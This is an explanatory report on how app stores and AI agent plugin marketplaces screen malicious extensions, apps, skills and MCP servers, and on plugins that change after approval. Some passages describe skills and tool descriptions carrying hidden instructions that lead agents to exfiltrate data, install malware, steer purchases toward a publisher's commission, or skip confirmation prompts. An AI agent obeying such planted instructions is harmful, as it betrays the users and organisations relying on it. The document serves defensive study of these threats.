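*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) uses a commercial archive of the store to study extensions that Google removed between July 2020 and May 2023. It covers 10,426 with malware and 15,404 that violated other policies, and adds 184 extensions with known security flaws. Together these extensions had 346 million users, including 280 million for those with malware. These totals count a person once for each extension they installed, so the number of people affected is lower.

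The malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after its last update. One extension, TeleApp, was last updated in December 2013 and stayed until Google labeled it malware in June 2022. Hsu and colleagues treat these times as lower bounds, because an extension may already have been malicious before its last update. But if the harmful behavior came from a server, it may have started long after the last update, in which case the extension was dangerous for only part of the time it was listed.

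User ratings didn't help distinguish malware from harmless extensions. Among extensions with at least one rating, the median score was 5 out of 5 for the harmless ones and 4.997 for the malware.

It is hard at first to see how this fits with Google's earlier results, in which half of the malware was gone within 25 minutes. The studies counted different things:

| Study | Malware counted | Measured from | Time until removal |
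|---|---|---|---|
| Jagpal and colleagues | Everything Google detected over three years | Creation of the extension | Half within 25 minutes |
| Hsu and colleagues | Extensions in a public archive of the store | Last update | 380 days on average |
| Moreno and colleagues | Extensions with close lookalikes | Release of the offending version | Median of 282 days |

The archive that Hsu and colleagues used copies the store once a day, so it would miss most extensions that stay up for only 25 minutes. The later studies therefore describe mainly what got past the first check. Google may well catch most malware almost immediately and still take most of a year to find the rest.

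The last row of the table comes from *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024), which followed the Chrome Web Store for four years. Of the extensions Google took down for any violation, 13% were gone within a month and 59% had stayed for more than a year. Some of that delay isn't a failure of admission review. In June 2021 Google banned sets of nearly identical extensions, such as wallpaper extensions. A wallpaper extension from 2020 could have complied with every rule when Google approved it, yet its whole time in the store counts toward these figures.

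### Copies of extensions that Google had removed

Moreno and colleagues also tested whether Google learns from its own removals. They collected 366,617 extensions and built a tool that compares them by what they do:

1. It reads each extension's manifest and code, then runs the code in a sandbox, and lists the browser functions that the code calls.
2. It turns that list into text, and a language model converts the text into 768 numbers, so that similar extensions get similar numbers.
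3. It groups extensions whose numbers are close together.
4. If Google has taken down at least one member of a group, the researchers treat the whole group as infringing, meaning that its members probably violate the store's policies.

There were 6,444 such groups with 100,957 extensions. Google had taken down 72% of these and developers had withdrawn 11%, while the remaining 17%, or 17,021 extensions, were still in the store. Of all the extensions in these groups, 86% were close copies of an earlier one that Google had taken down. (The paper calls an extension "vetted" if Google removed it, not if Google approved it, which makes its title and abstract easy to misread.)

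The 86% figure needs careful interpretation. The method only groups extensions that have lookalikes, which partly explains the high share of copies. The paper's totals imply that Google took down about 150,000 extensions over the four years, and only about half of them are in these groups. The tool assessed similarity correctly for 83% of 220 test pairs. Most of the largest groups consist of wallpaper extensions for new tabs, many of which were more of a nuisance than a danger.

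Smaller cases that anyone can check provide better evidence. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions that shared the same background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations, one each in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. A simple code comparison after the first removal would have found the other eight. The researchers conclude that Google's reviewers weren't checking for code similarity, at least at that time.

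Another of their examples shows how matching code can mislead. A malicious extension posing as a cryptocurrency wallet had the same code as a harmless one called G-Eye. G-Eye lacked two of the fake wallet's permissions, so the harmful part of its code could not run. An update that added two words to its manifest would have activated that part.

Removing an extension from one store doesn't remove it from others either. Chaudhry and colleagues found 11 extensions that Google had removed from Chrome's store as malware but that Microsoft still offered for its Edge browser. They had almost 134,000 users and had stayed in Microsoft's store for an average of 551 days after the Chrome removal. When the researchers reported seven extensions to Microsoft in December 2025, it confirmed and removed five within a day.

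### Why trained detectors fail on new extensions

An obvious remedy is to train a detector on the extensions Google has removed. In *It's not Easy*, Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025) tried this with 7,140 malicious extensions and 63,598 that they assumed to be harmless because they had stayed in the store. One detector used the code, another used metadata such as permissions, file counts and descriptions, and a third used both. After training on a random 80% of the extensions, all three classified about 98% of the rest correctly.

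They then tried the detectors on about 35,000 extensions that developers had published or updated in 2023. In the laboratory, the combined detector had wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless extensions. At that rate, it should have raised about 390 false alarms among the 30,004 new extensions it could read, plus a flag for each malicious one it caught, but it flagged 2,965. All three detectors flagged 1,131 extensions, and the researchers examined 200 of these by hand. They confirmed 40 as malicious, including six that stole login details for popular websites. Google had removed another 28 of the 1,131 as malware. At least 68 malicious extensions, with more than 13 million users, had therefore passed Google's review. However, most of the flags that the researchers checked were false alarms or unproven.

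To find out what had gone wrong, Rosenzweig and colleagues retrained the detectors without any malicious extensions from 2023 and measured how many they missed:

| Detector | Malware last updated before 2023 that it missed | Malware from 2023 that it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 3.7% | 54.1% |
| Source code | 6.1% | 78.5% |
| Both | 3.8% | 66.2% |

The researchers attribute this to concept drift, which means that what a detector must recognize changes over time. A random split of the data hides the problem because it puts extensions from the same period, and often from the same family, in both the training and test sets.

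The features that the metadata detector relied on help explain why its performance fell so much over time. The most important was the number of files, with a median of 141 in malicious extensions and 16 in harmless ones. Words such as "tab" and "wallpaper" in the description also ranked highly. These features describe one large wave of malicious extensions. They have little to do with stealing passwords, and an attacker can change all of them without weakening the attack.

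Attackers may also adapt to the review process itself. Google tells developers that requesting access to every website will slow their review. Hsu and colleagues found that harmless extensions often request it anyway, while malicious ones tend to list individual sites instead, and a quarter of them list 198 or more. They suggest that the developers of these malicious extensions may be trying to avoid closer inspection. Google can't simply keep its criteria secret, because honest developers find them useful, but any fixed list of warning signs gradually loses its value.

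Commercial scanners are no substitute for store review. VirusTotal runs a file through more than 70 antivirus engines, but only 173 of the 7,140 extensions that Google had already identified as malicious were flagged by more than one engine. By that standard, VirusTotal missed 97.6% of them.

Watching extensions in use can work better. *Malicious Browser Extensions at Scale* (DeKoven, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reports that Facebook, which could see what extensions did on its own site, identified more than 1,700 distinct malicious ones in six weeks. This approach finds an extension only after somebody has installed it, but the extension can no longer escape detection by delaying its malicious behavior or getting its instructions from a server.

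### How unwanted apps reach phones

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) measured how well store review on Android keeps out unwanted apps compared with the alternatives. It used records from 12 million phones that ran a security company's software between June and September 2019. Android usually stores the name of the program that installed each app, so the researchers could trace where apps had come from. They counted an app as unwanted if enough of VirusTotal's engines flagged it, which covers both malware and nuisances such as abusive advertising.

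Google's Play store accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of unwanted ones. Only 0.6% of installations from Play were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other app stores and 3.8% from direct web downloads. Play was the safest of the large sources, but it still delivered the most unwanted apps because people got most of their apps there.

A rate of 0.6% sounds negligible, but it adds up. Someone who installs 50 apps from Play has about a one-in-four chance of getting at least one unwanted app, if the installations are independent:

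$$1 - 0.994^{50} \approx 26\%$$

This roughly fits the finding that 10% to 24% of the phones encountered an unwanted app during the four months, depending on how many engines had to agree. Kotzias and colleagues consider this range conservative because they counted every app they couldn't check as harmless. The worldwide rate may be higher, since the phones all belonged to one company's customers and relatively few were in China, where other app stores are more common.

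Some unwanted apps reached phones without a new decision by the user. Phone makers and carriers made 6% of unwanted installations, either by preinstalling apps or through their own software. Another 4.8% came from restoring a backup, which can transfer an unwanted app from an old phone to a new one. Copying an agent's configuration to a new machine could transfer a bad plugin in the same way.

Google (2026) reports that in 2025 it kept more than 1.75 million apps that violated its policies out of Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. TechSpot gives the 2024 figures as 2.36 million apps and 158,000 accounts. Google presents its results as evidence that better defenses are discouraging bad developers. That may be right, but the store would also block fewer apps if it had become worse at detecting them. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent estimate of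 how many bad apps got through, like the one Kotzias and colleagues made for 2019.

Google also reports that its on-phone scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play in 2025. A store's review can't protect users who bypass the store, and an agent's user can do that just by copying a folder of instructions from a colleague.

### What carries over to agents

Google's reviewers look for malice and policy violations. An evaluator of agents also needs to know whether a plugin makes an agent more capable, which a plugin can do without being malicious or breaking any policy. The flood-frequency skill in SkillsBench is one example, and a store that caught every malicious package would still be right to list it. Neither the 96.5% from WebEval nor the 0.6% from Play estimates how often review would catch a plugin that pushes an agent past a capability limit, because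 the stores never tried to detect such plugins.

Even for malice, the rates don't transfer well to skills. An extension's code does much the same thing in every copy of Chrome, whereas a skill's instructions work only through a model, which may follow, misread or ignore them. The verdict on a skill therefore depends partly on which agent will use it. Permissions are also less informative for skills. A Chrome reviewer can compare the permissions an extension requests with its purpose, and Chrome limits the extension to those permissions. A harness doesn't necessarily limit a skill to what it declares.

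Comparing new submissions with earlier ones should transfer better. If paired evaluations show that a skill raises a model's score on a dangerous task by ten points, close copies of that skill probably raise it by about as much, and an evaluator could find them without testing every skill in a directory. The screenshot extensions suggest that the comparison is worth automating, and G-Eye suggests that it should cover permissions as well as code.

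Approving a snapshot has the same weakness for agent plugins as for extensions and apps, and the problem is worse with remote MCP servers. Chrome's reviewers have the extension's whole package, while a reviewer of a remote server may see only the tool descriptions and whatever the server returned that day. Ordinary updates and changes of ownership can also make an approval out of date.

An approval can become outdated even if the plugin stays the same. Google removed one extension from the Chrome store in July 2024 without publishing a reason, then labeled it malware in March 2025. No new version had come out in between, and only the reviewers' judgment had changed. When a review measures capability, the agent using the plugin can change too. A directory that tested the slide-deck package with GPT-6 Astra in October would have to test it again to know what it adds to GPT-6.2.

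## How agent plugin marketplaces are screened

Some of the marketplaces where agents find plugins opened without any mandatory security check. The larger ones now run automated scanners. ClawHub added scanning in February 2026, after attackers had uploaded large amounts of malware to it. By March, marketplaces' scanners had flagged 6.0% of the skills on one marketplace and 46.8% on another.

Some of the confusion about these figures comes from their terms. A malicious skill is one its author designed to do harm, such as by stealing passwords. A vulnerable skill contains a mistake that someone else could exploit, though its author may have meant well. A suspicious skill is one in which a check found something a person should review, and many of these turn out to be fine.

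### Where agents get plugins

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, describe how three skill marketplaces worked in March 2026:

| Marketplace | Skills on March 9 | Where the files are | How a skill gets listed | Security check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 18,412 | On ClawHub | The author uploads it, using a GitHub account | VirusTotal and an AI-based scanner |
| skills.sh | 86,800 | On GitHub | Automatically, after somebody installs it with the site's tool | Outside companies' scanners |
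| SkillsDirectory | 36,109 | On GitHub | The author submits it and the site moderates | More than 50 fixed rules |

The firm's agent may well have found its slide-deck package on skills.sh, which Vercel runs. The site first detects a skill when somebody installs it, so at least one person has to install a new skill before the site would audit it. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, three security companies (Gen, Socket and Snyk) audit the skills. The site hides malicious skills from its search results and rankings, but anyone with a direct link can still install them after seeing a warning. The install tool also displays the audit results. Displaying them helps less when an agent installs the skill, because Vercel's own find-skills has the agent skip the confirmation prompts.

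Other sites screen skills less strictly. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which collected skills from public repositories without mandatory security review. The paper also quotes Anthropic's documentation, which leaves the review to users by advising them to install skills only from trusted sources and to "thoroughly audit untrusted skills".

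Agents also get plugins from MCP registries and from directories run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The large studies cover skills on open marketplaces, so their percentages don't apply to these sources. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite early research that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of MCP servers and tool poisoning (harmful instructions hidden in a tool's description) in 5.5%.

### The malware campaign on ClawHub

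At the start of February 2026 the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube summarizers. Their documentation told users to first install another program, which stole passwords, wallets and browser data.

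By February 16, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, while their share had fallen from 11.9% to 7.7%.

Other researchers counted far fewer in about the same period. In *Technical Report*, a Snyk study, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) manually confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, mainly from ClawHub. *ClawdPwned* identified 49 of 2,556 as likely malicious. Both shares are about 2%. The Snyk team hadn't had time to review everything its scanners flagged, so 76 is a minimum. One campaign accounts for nearly all of Koi's total. Without it, Koi would have found six malicious skills, or 0.2%, so a study's result depends heavily on how many of that campaign's near-copies it catches.

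ClawHub responded by adding scans by VirusTotal. OpenClaw described the new process at the time:

1. When an author publishes a skill, ClawHub bundles its files and computes a fingerprint of the bundle.
2. If VirusTotal has already analyzed a bundle with that fingerprint, ClawHub uses the existing result. Otherwise it uploads the bundle.
3. A language model reads the instructions and any scripts, and summarizes what the code does. (VirusTotal (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash for this.)
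4. ClawHub approves a benign skill automatically, puts a warning on a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
5. It scans every active skill again each day.

OpenClaw warned that virus scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can contain harmful instructions to an agent, written in ordinary language, that a virus scanner would not recognize.

ClawHub has changed its checks several times since. By June, an AI reviewer called ClawScan was weighing results from VirusTotal, from a search for dangerous code patterns, and from SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner for risks specific to agents. OpenClaw said every skill now had to go through this process before publication. SkillSpector's findings were only advisory. OpenClaw's current documentation, *Security Audits*, lists ClawScan's own analysis, SkillSpector and a Tencent scanner. The page used to list VirusTotal but no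 longer does.

### Malicious skills that passed the new checks

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were its main defenses. It found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked:

- Two posed as assistants for financial traders and led to a program that steals data from Macs. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's audit passed one of them and had no verdict on the other.
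- One carried malware from the original campaign, but the scanners apparently hadn't analyzed the whole file. Another security company had publicly described this skill in March, and it was still available in mid-May.
- One claimed to compare financial products. It fetched a list from its publisher's server and told the agent to recommend those products through links that earned the publisher a commission.
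- One had agents pool cryptocurrency for a scheme in which the operator bought a new token first, at the lowest price.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five is a small number for a marketplace of that size, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so readers can't calculate a miss rate. The kinds of failure are more informative than the count. The first three skills were known attacks or resembled them, much like the copies of banned extensions that stayed in the Chrome store. The last two are harder for a malware scanner to detect because the harm is in what the agent recommends or buys.

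The problem extends beyond ClawHub. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports on a campaign that spread malware through copies of popular coding skills. On November 26, AIR Security counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malware, 413 of them copies of other repositories. One malicious skill was still on skills.sh with a pass from all three audits.

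Popularity doesn't show that a skill is safe either. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes one family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads. There may be far fewer victims, since one person can download a skill repeatedly and, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, download counts can be inflated.

### How a quarter of skills came to count as vulnerable

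The best-known prevalence figure comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who collected 42,447 skills in December 2025, before the ClawHub campaign. After removing duplicates, very short skills and others they couldn't use, they had 31,132. They then checked these in stages:

1. One scanner searched the instructions and scripts for risky patterns, such as code that sends data to an outside address. A second looked for hidden instructions, exposed passwords and similar problems.
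2. A skill became a candidate if either scanner flagged it. There were 12,847 candidates, and both scanners had flagged only 128 of them.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each candidate and judged whether it was vulnerable. The team required more confidence to clear a skill that the first scanner had flagged than to confirm the problem.

At least one vulnerability appeared in 8,126 skills, or 26.1%. The odds of having one were about twice as high for skills with scripts as for skills with only instructions.

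To check the method, two security researchers labeled 200 skills by hand without seeing its results. They judged 63 vulnerable. The method had flagged 60 skills, of which 52 were among the 63. Its precision, the share of flagged skills that were really vulnerable, was therefore 86.7%, and its recall, the share of vulnerable skills it found, was 82.5%. Dividing one by the other gives a rough correction for both kinds of error:

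$$26.1\% \times \frac{0.867}{0.825} \approx 27\%$$

The errors nearly cancel, so 26.1% is a reasonable estimate of the share of skills that are vulnerable by the researchers' definition. Their range of 23% to 30% may be too narrow, because they calculated the 4.7-point margin of error on precision from all 200 sampled skills. Precision depends only on the 60 flagged skills, which give a margin of nearly 9 points.

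The definition is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. It covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, even unintentionally. It can therefore include both a skill that steals credentials and one that doesn't specify exact versions of the outside packages it uses. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably tell these cases apart.

They also report that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". This figure may include harmless skills, because the severity depends only on the pattern. One such pattern is reading login tokens, which a legitimate tool for managing a website may have to do.

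### Why the flagged share runs from 6.0% to 46.8%

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from the three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. (The paper calls these skills "malicious" in one place and "suspicious" in another. The second word is more accurate.)

One possible explanation is that ClawHub simply had worse skills. To test that, one has to run the same scanner on both sites, which the team did with a scanner from Cisco and with its own analysis based on GPT-5.3:

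| Scanner | Flagged on ClawHub | Flagged on skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | 41.9% | – |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | – |
| Gen | – | 13.8% |
| Snyk | – | 7.7% |
| Socket | – | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |

The gap of nearly 24 points between the two sites shrinks to 11.5 with the GPT-5.3 analysis and to less than 3 with Cisco's scanner, so most of the gap comes from the choice of scanner. Some of the rest may reflect real differences, since 44.1% of ClawHub's skills contained scripts, compared with 11.8% to 15.7% elsewhere. The comparison doesn't include SkillsDirectory, so it is less clear how much of that site's low figure comes from its rules and how much from its skills.

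It also matters how many scanners have to agree. Five scanners had checked the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. The shares below follow from the number that each skill had against it:

| Scanners that must flag a skill | Skills that count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 8,402 | 31.0% |
| At least two | 2,370 | 8.7% |
| At least three | 741 | 2.7% |
| At least four | 201 | 0.7% |
| All five | 33 | 0.1% |

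The same skills on the same site can therefore produce very different headline figures. If a marketplace warns about every skill that any one scanner flags, its figure can also rise when it adds a scanner, even if no skill has changed.

### What the repository context changed

Most scanners read a skill by itself, but many skills are one folder in a larger software project. If a skill reads login tokens, that looks bad in isolation and quite ordinary in a project for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how much this matters:

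1. They took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as high-risk. This gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository.
2. They left out skills from ClawHub, which have no surrounding GitHub project, and skills that weren't in a folder of their own. They drew 3,000 of the remaining pairs at random and managed to download 2,887.
3. A language model compared each skill with the project's description and up to three of its code files. It judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious.
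4. They combined this with the repository's age, activity and popularity.

About 72% of the skills matched their project's subject at least moderately well. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious, even though two scanners had already agreed that every skill in the sample was high-risk.

The paper's 0.52% is a share of a sample of flagged skills, and that sample excludes the marketplace with the largest known malware campaign. The abstract makes it easy to misread the figure as a share of all 238,180 skills or as a corrected version of ClawHub's 46.8%.

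The 0.52% may also underestimate how many of those flagged skills were malicious. The 15 are skills that fit their repositories, where the repositories also look suspicious, so a malicious skill slipped into an honest project would not be among them. This does happen, as 20 of AIR Security's 487 repositories belonged to real developers and had received the malware through a stolen access token. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker can also write a whole project to match the skill.

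In the study's small manual check, two reviewers judged all 18 repositories still available from a random sample of 20 to be benign. Those 18 clean results are compatible with a true rate of malicious repositories as high as 15%, by the same reasoning as for simulated histories in a sandbox. The study is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms when they ignore context, but weaker evidence that nearly all the alarms were false.

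Running the method on the full sample of 3,000 cost about $24, so a marketplace could afford to add it to its scans.

### ClawHub's own records

In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) published ClawScan's verdicts on 67,453 skills that were public on May 31. The team came from OpenClaw and NVIDIA, which built two of the tools involved. ClawScan classified 61.9% of the skills as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) as malicious.

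"Suspicious" here means a user should review the skill before trusting it. One example is a controller for Roku television devices by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It works as described, but it also accepts commands through channels that its documentation doesn't properly disclose.

The three scanners behind these verdicts rarely agreed. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the pattern search 6.6%, but only 0.69% of skills were flagged by all three. The paper stresses that no two scanners shared more than 10.4% of their combined flags. That figure exaggerates the disagreement a little, because a scanner that flags about half of all skills can't share a large fraction of combined flags with one that flags under 8%. A fairer measure is the share of VirusTotal's flagged skills that SkillSpector also flagged, which was 63%, compared with about 49% if the two were unrelated.

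Koc and colleagues think the scanners' results differ because they check for different things. VirusTotal detects known malware in files, while SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and how much access it requests. The results for skills judged malicious seem to support this, since VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of them and SkillSpector only 6.8%. But SkillSpector had also flagged 32.7% of the clean skills, about five times the rate for malicious ones. If it were only failing to detect malware, it should have flagged malicious skills about as often as others. The data counts missing results as negative, which could explain part of the gap.

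None of these figures measures accuracy, because ClawScan is a language model that sees the scanners' results before it decides, and no person checked the published labels. The labels can also shift. VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of ClawHub's skills in the March study, but about 8% of those it had a result for at the end of May, when ClawHub had several times as many skills. The two studies may also have counted different parts of VirusTotal's output, since the later one describes antivirus engines and reputation checks, while the February process relied on a language model's verdict.

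Side by side, the published figures look like this:

| Source | Skills covered | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Two other marketplaces, December 2025 | 26.1% | Vulnerable, including risky patterns |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mainly ClawHub, early February 2026 | 13.4% | At least one critical issue, according to scanners |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same skills | 1.9% | Malicious, confirmed by a person |
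| Koi | ClawHub, early February | 11.9% | Malicious, confirmed by a person |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub, March | 46.8% | Flagged by the marketplace's scanners |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, May 31 | 37.8% | Suspicious, according to ClawScan |
| Koc and colleagues | The same skills | 0.3% | Malicious, according to ClawScan |

The share of malicious skills on ClawHub fell from 11.9% to 0.3%, which may partly reflect better screening. But the last row covers only skills still public on one day, so it leaves out those ClawHub had already removed.

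### Access is not the same as capability

ClawHub gives every release a risk level, which its documentation explains with the question "How much power is here?" A skill that can publish content through a user's account might get a medium rating. Some audits on skills.sh also cover capabilities. One by Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) includes a "capability inventory" that lists the agent's ability to run commands and write files.

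ClawHub rates skills by their affordances, such as access to passwords or accounts, rather than by the capabilities they add. The flood-frequency skill in SkillsBench needs no password or account, so ClawHub would probably rate it low-risk however much it improved an agent's results.

A skill containing a dangerous laboratory procedure could pass ClawHub's main test, coherence, which requires a skill's name, description, requested access and contents to match what users would expect. An accurate procedure with an honest title meets that standard. A rule about acceptable use might still exclude it, and ClawScan sometimes considers what a skill would help its user do to others. It classified one browser automation skill as malicious because the skill openly promoted getting around websites' defenses against bots, even though the person installing it might come to no harm. But a reviewer can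 apply such a rule only by recognizing the skill's purpose, and neither the rule nor the verdict shows how much the skill adds to what an agent can do.

Measuring a skill's effect on an agent requires a paired evaluation, which runs the same tasks with and without the skill. Tessl has done this for about 500 public skills, but only on ordinary tasks. Testing all 67,453 skills in the ClawHub data, with one task per skill and three runs in each condition, would take about 405,000 runs for a single agent. Few directories would pay for that, let alone repeat it for every new model.

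A directory could test a small subset instead, but the prevalence studies tend to set aside the skills that matter most. Liu, Wang and colleagues' method flagged 67.4% of the security and attack-testing skills in their categorized sample. They treat such skills as a source of false alarms, since many are legitimate tools, and report that precision improves without them. Holzbauer and colleagues likewise don't count a repository as suspicious if it is a security tool. Both choices make sense for finding malware, but an evaluator who wanted to know whether plugins make an agent better at breaking into computers would start with those skills.

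## Plugins that change after they are approved

Suppose a directory tested the firm's slide-deck package thoroughly in October and approved it. By November, the firm could be running a different version without having chosen to. The developer may have published an update or sold the package. Someone may have broken into the developer's account or altered another package that this one depends on. If the package relies on a remote server, the server's operator can change what the package does without publishing a new version. A takeover occurs when someone new gains control of an approved plugin, whether by sale, transfer or a compromised account.

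Nearly all the documented cases involve malware, because people investigate theft. Nobody would write an incident report about an update that made the slide-deck package much better at extracting data from websites. The cases are therefore good evidence of how changes reach users and how long they can go unnoticed, but not of how often plugins change in ways that matter to an evaluator.

### Ordinary updates

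iRecorder, a screen recorder for Android, had no malicious features when it appeared on Google Play on September 19, 2021. ESET (2023), the security company that discovered the problem, found that a version from August 2022 could also record through the microphone and copy files from the phone. The app had more than 50,000 installations by March 2023. Google removed it after ESET's report, so the malicious version was apparently available for at least seven months.

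The update needed no new permissions, since a screen recorder has good reasons to use the microphone and read files. A store that re-examined apps only when their permissions changed would have missed it. ESET considers it rare for a malicious update to come after such a long wait. It found no evidence of whether the developer had planned the malicious update from the start.

The closest case among agent plugins is postmark-mcp, an MCP server that sends email through the Postmark service. According to Postmark, an impostor published it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions were harmless, but version 1.0.16 secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside server. The agent's user would have seen emails going out as usual.

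ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to September 15, 2025, and the malicious version to September 17. The package therefore had a clean record of only two days, although Koi, which discovered the change, describes a tool that developers had come to rely on every day. Koi also reports 1,500 downloads a week, but Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* puts the all-time total at 1,643. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organizations relies on a guess that about a fifth of a week's downloads were in active use.

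The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but the installed copies kept running.

A harmful update can also do nothing at first. In July 2026, SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* reported on a browser extension with more than 1.6 million downloads. Version 7.0.18 contained code to collect the addresses of websites people visited, but the collection was off by default. An evaluator who only watched the extension run would have missed this code, but might have found it by comparing the new version's code with the previous version's. Google and Microsoft removed the extension from their stores, but people who had already installed it remained at risk.

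### Sale and transfer

The Great Suspender was a free Chrome extension that saved memory by suspending unused tabs. It had about two million users. McConnell (2021), in *Malware in open-source web extensions*, recounts its takeover as one of the dozen or so people who investigated it:

- **June 2020:** The creator transferred the extension to a new maintainer, whom he didn't identify, and mentioned a purchase.
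- **October 2020:** The new owner released a version that ran a script from an unrelated website. The release didn't match the public source code and came without a list of changes.
- **November 2020:** The owner released a version without the script. Most existing installations never received it, apparently because the October version had switched off automatic updates.
- **February 4, 2021:** Google removed the extension from the store and from users' browsers, which closed millions of suspended tabs.

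According to CNCF TAG Security's *The Great Suspender*, Microsoft Edge was reportedly flagging the extension as malware by November 23, more than two months before Google acted. McConnell had found the problem by chance, when he was bored and looked for the list of changes. People who discovered it tended to uninstall the extension and stop following the discussion, so the warnings disappeared under newer posts.

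New owners can act much faster. QuickLens, an extension for searching on-screen content, was up for sale two days after its publication in October 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its owner changed on February 1, 2026, and that a malicious update followed on February 17. The extension kept its original functions. eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware* reports that it had about 7,000 users and had held the store's "Featured" badge. It is no longer in the store. ShotBird, an extension from the same original developer, received its badge in January 2025 and passed to a new owner about a year later.

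An attacker can take over a package without buying it. Arch Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, has a user repository where volunteers can adopt abandoned packages. In *Malicious commits*, a message to an Arch mailing list, a maintainer describes giving up a package and seeing a new user adopt it and add a malicious script the next day. In *Solution to the AUR crisis*, a forum user, MTu08 (2026), says around 1,700 abandoned packages were affected, though this isn't an official count.

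One possible defense is to treat a change of owner as a major new version, which many users' software wouldn't install automatically. npm discussed this for its registry but noted that it is hard to tell when ownership has changed, since a project may just add a maintainer, and that a new owner's security fix would look like an update that could break things.

### Compromised accounts and build systems

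Cyberhaven, a data security company, had a Chrome extension with more than 400,000 users, according to LayerX (2024). On December 24, 2024, an attacker gained access to the company's Chrome Web Store account and submitted an altered copy of the extension. Google reviewed and approved it (Cyberhaven, 2024).

Ting (2024), the company's chief executive, gives a timeline in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it*. The malicious code became active at 1:32 a.m. UTC on December 25. The security team detected it more than 22 hours later, at 11:54 p.m., and removed the package within an hour. The code stayed active until 2:50 a.m. on December 26, perhaps because some browsers took longer to receive the replacement. Only browsers that updated during those 25 hours got the bad version, so 400,000 is an upper limit on the number of victims. Cyberhaven's *Final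 analysis* (2025) cites an outside investigation that found more than 30 other extensions potentially compromised in the same campaign, with over 2.6 million users in total.

An attacker who can alter a plugin's source code can compromise the plugin without access to its store account. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that someone added malicious code to the public repository of Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon's release process then included the code in version 1.84.0. The code was designed to call Amazon's command-line coding agent, according to the vulnerability record in releasealert.dev's *aws/aws-toolkit-vscode*, but it contained a syntax error and never worked. AWS withdrew the version and told users to install 1.85.0. Its bulletin of July 23, 2025, doesn't give the number of people who had installed 1.84.0.

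Cyberhaven could withdraw the bad version quickly because the legitimate owner still controlled the listing and was monitoring it. After a sale, the person who controls the listing is usually the one who made the change, so users, outside researchers or the store have to discover it. That probably explains much of the difference between one day for Cyberhaven and four months for The Great Suspender.

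### A changed dependency

A plugin can change even when nobody edits its code. Most software relies on packages that other people maintain, and unless a plugin specifies an exact version of each, the installer may fetch the newest version.

This happened to an engineer at the company FutureSearch on March 24, 2026. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* gives roughly this sequence:

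1. The code editor Cursor automatically started one of the company's own MCP servers, which was mostly out of use by then.
2. The server relied on LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to language models, and didn't specify a version.
3. The installer fetched the newest version, which attackers had uploaded minutes earlier.
4. A mistake in the malware overloaded the engineer's computer, which is how anyone noticed.

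PyPI, the main registry for Python software, quarantined the package after FutureSearch reported it. Two malicious versions had been available for 46 minutes in total. During that time, people and automated systems downloaded them 46,996 times, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. An automated system can download the same package many times, so the number of downloads is not the number of victims.

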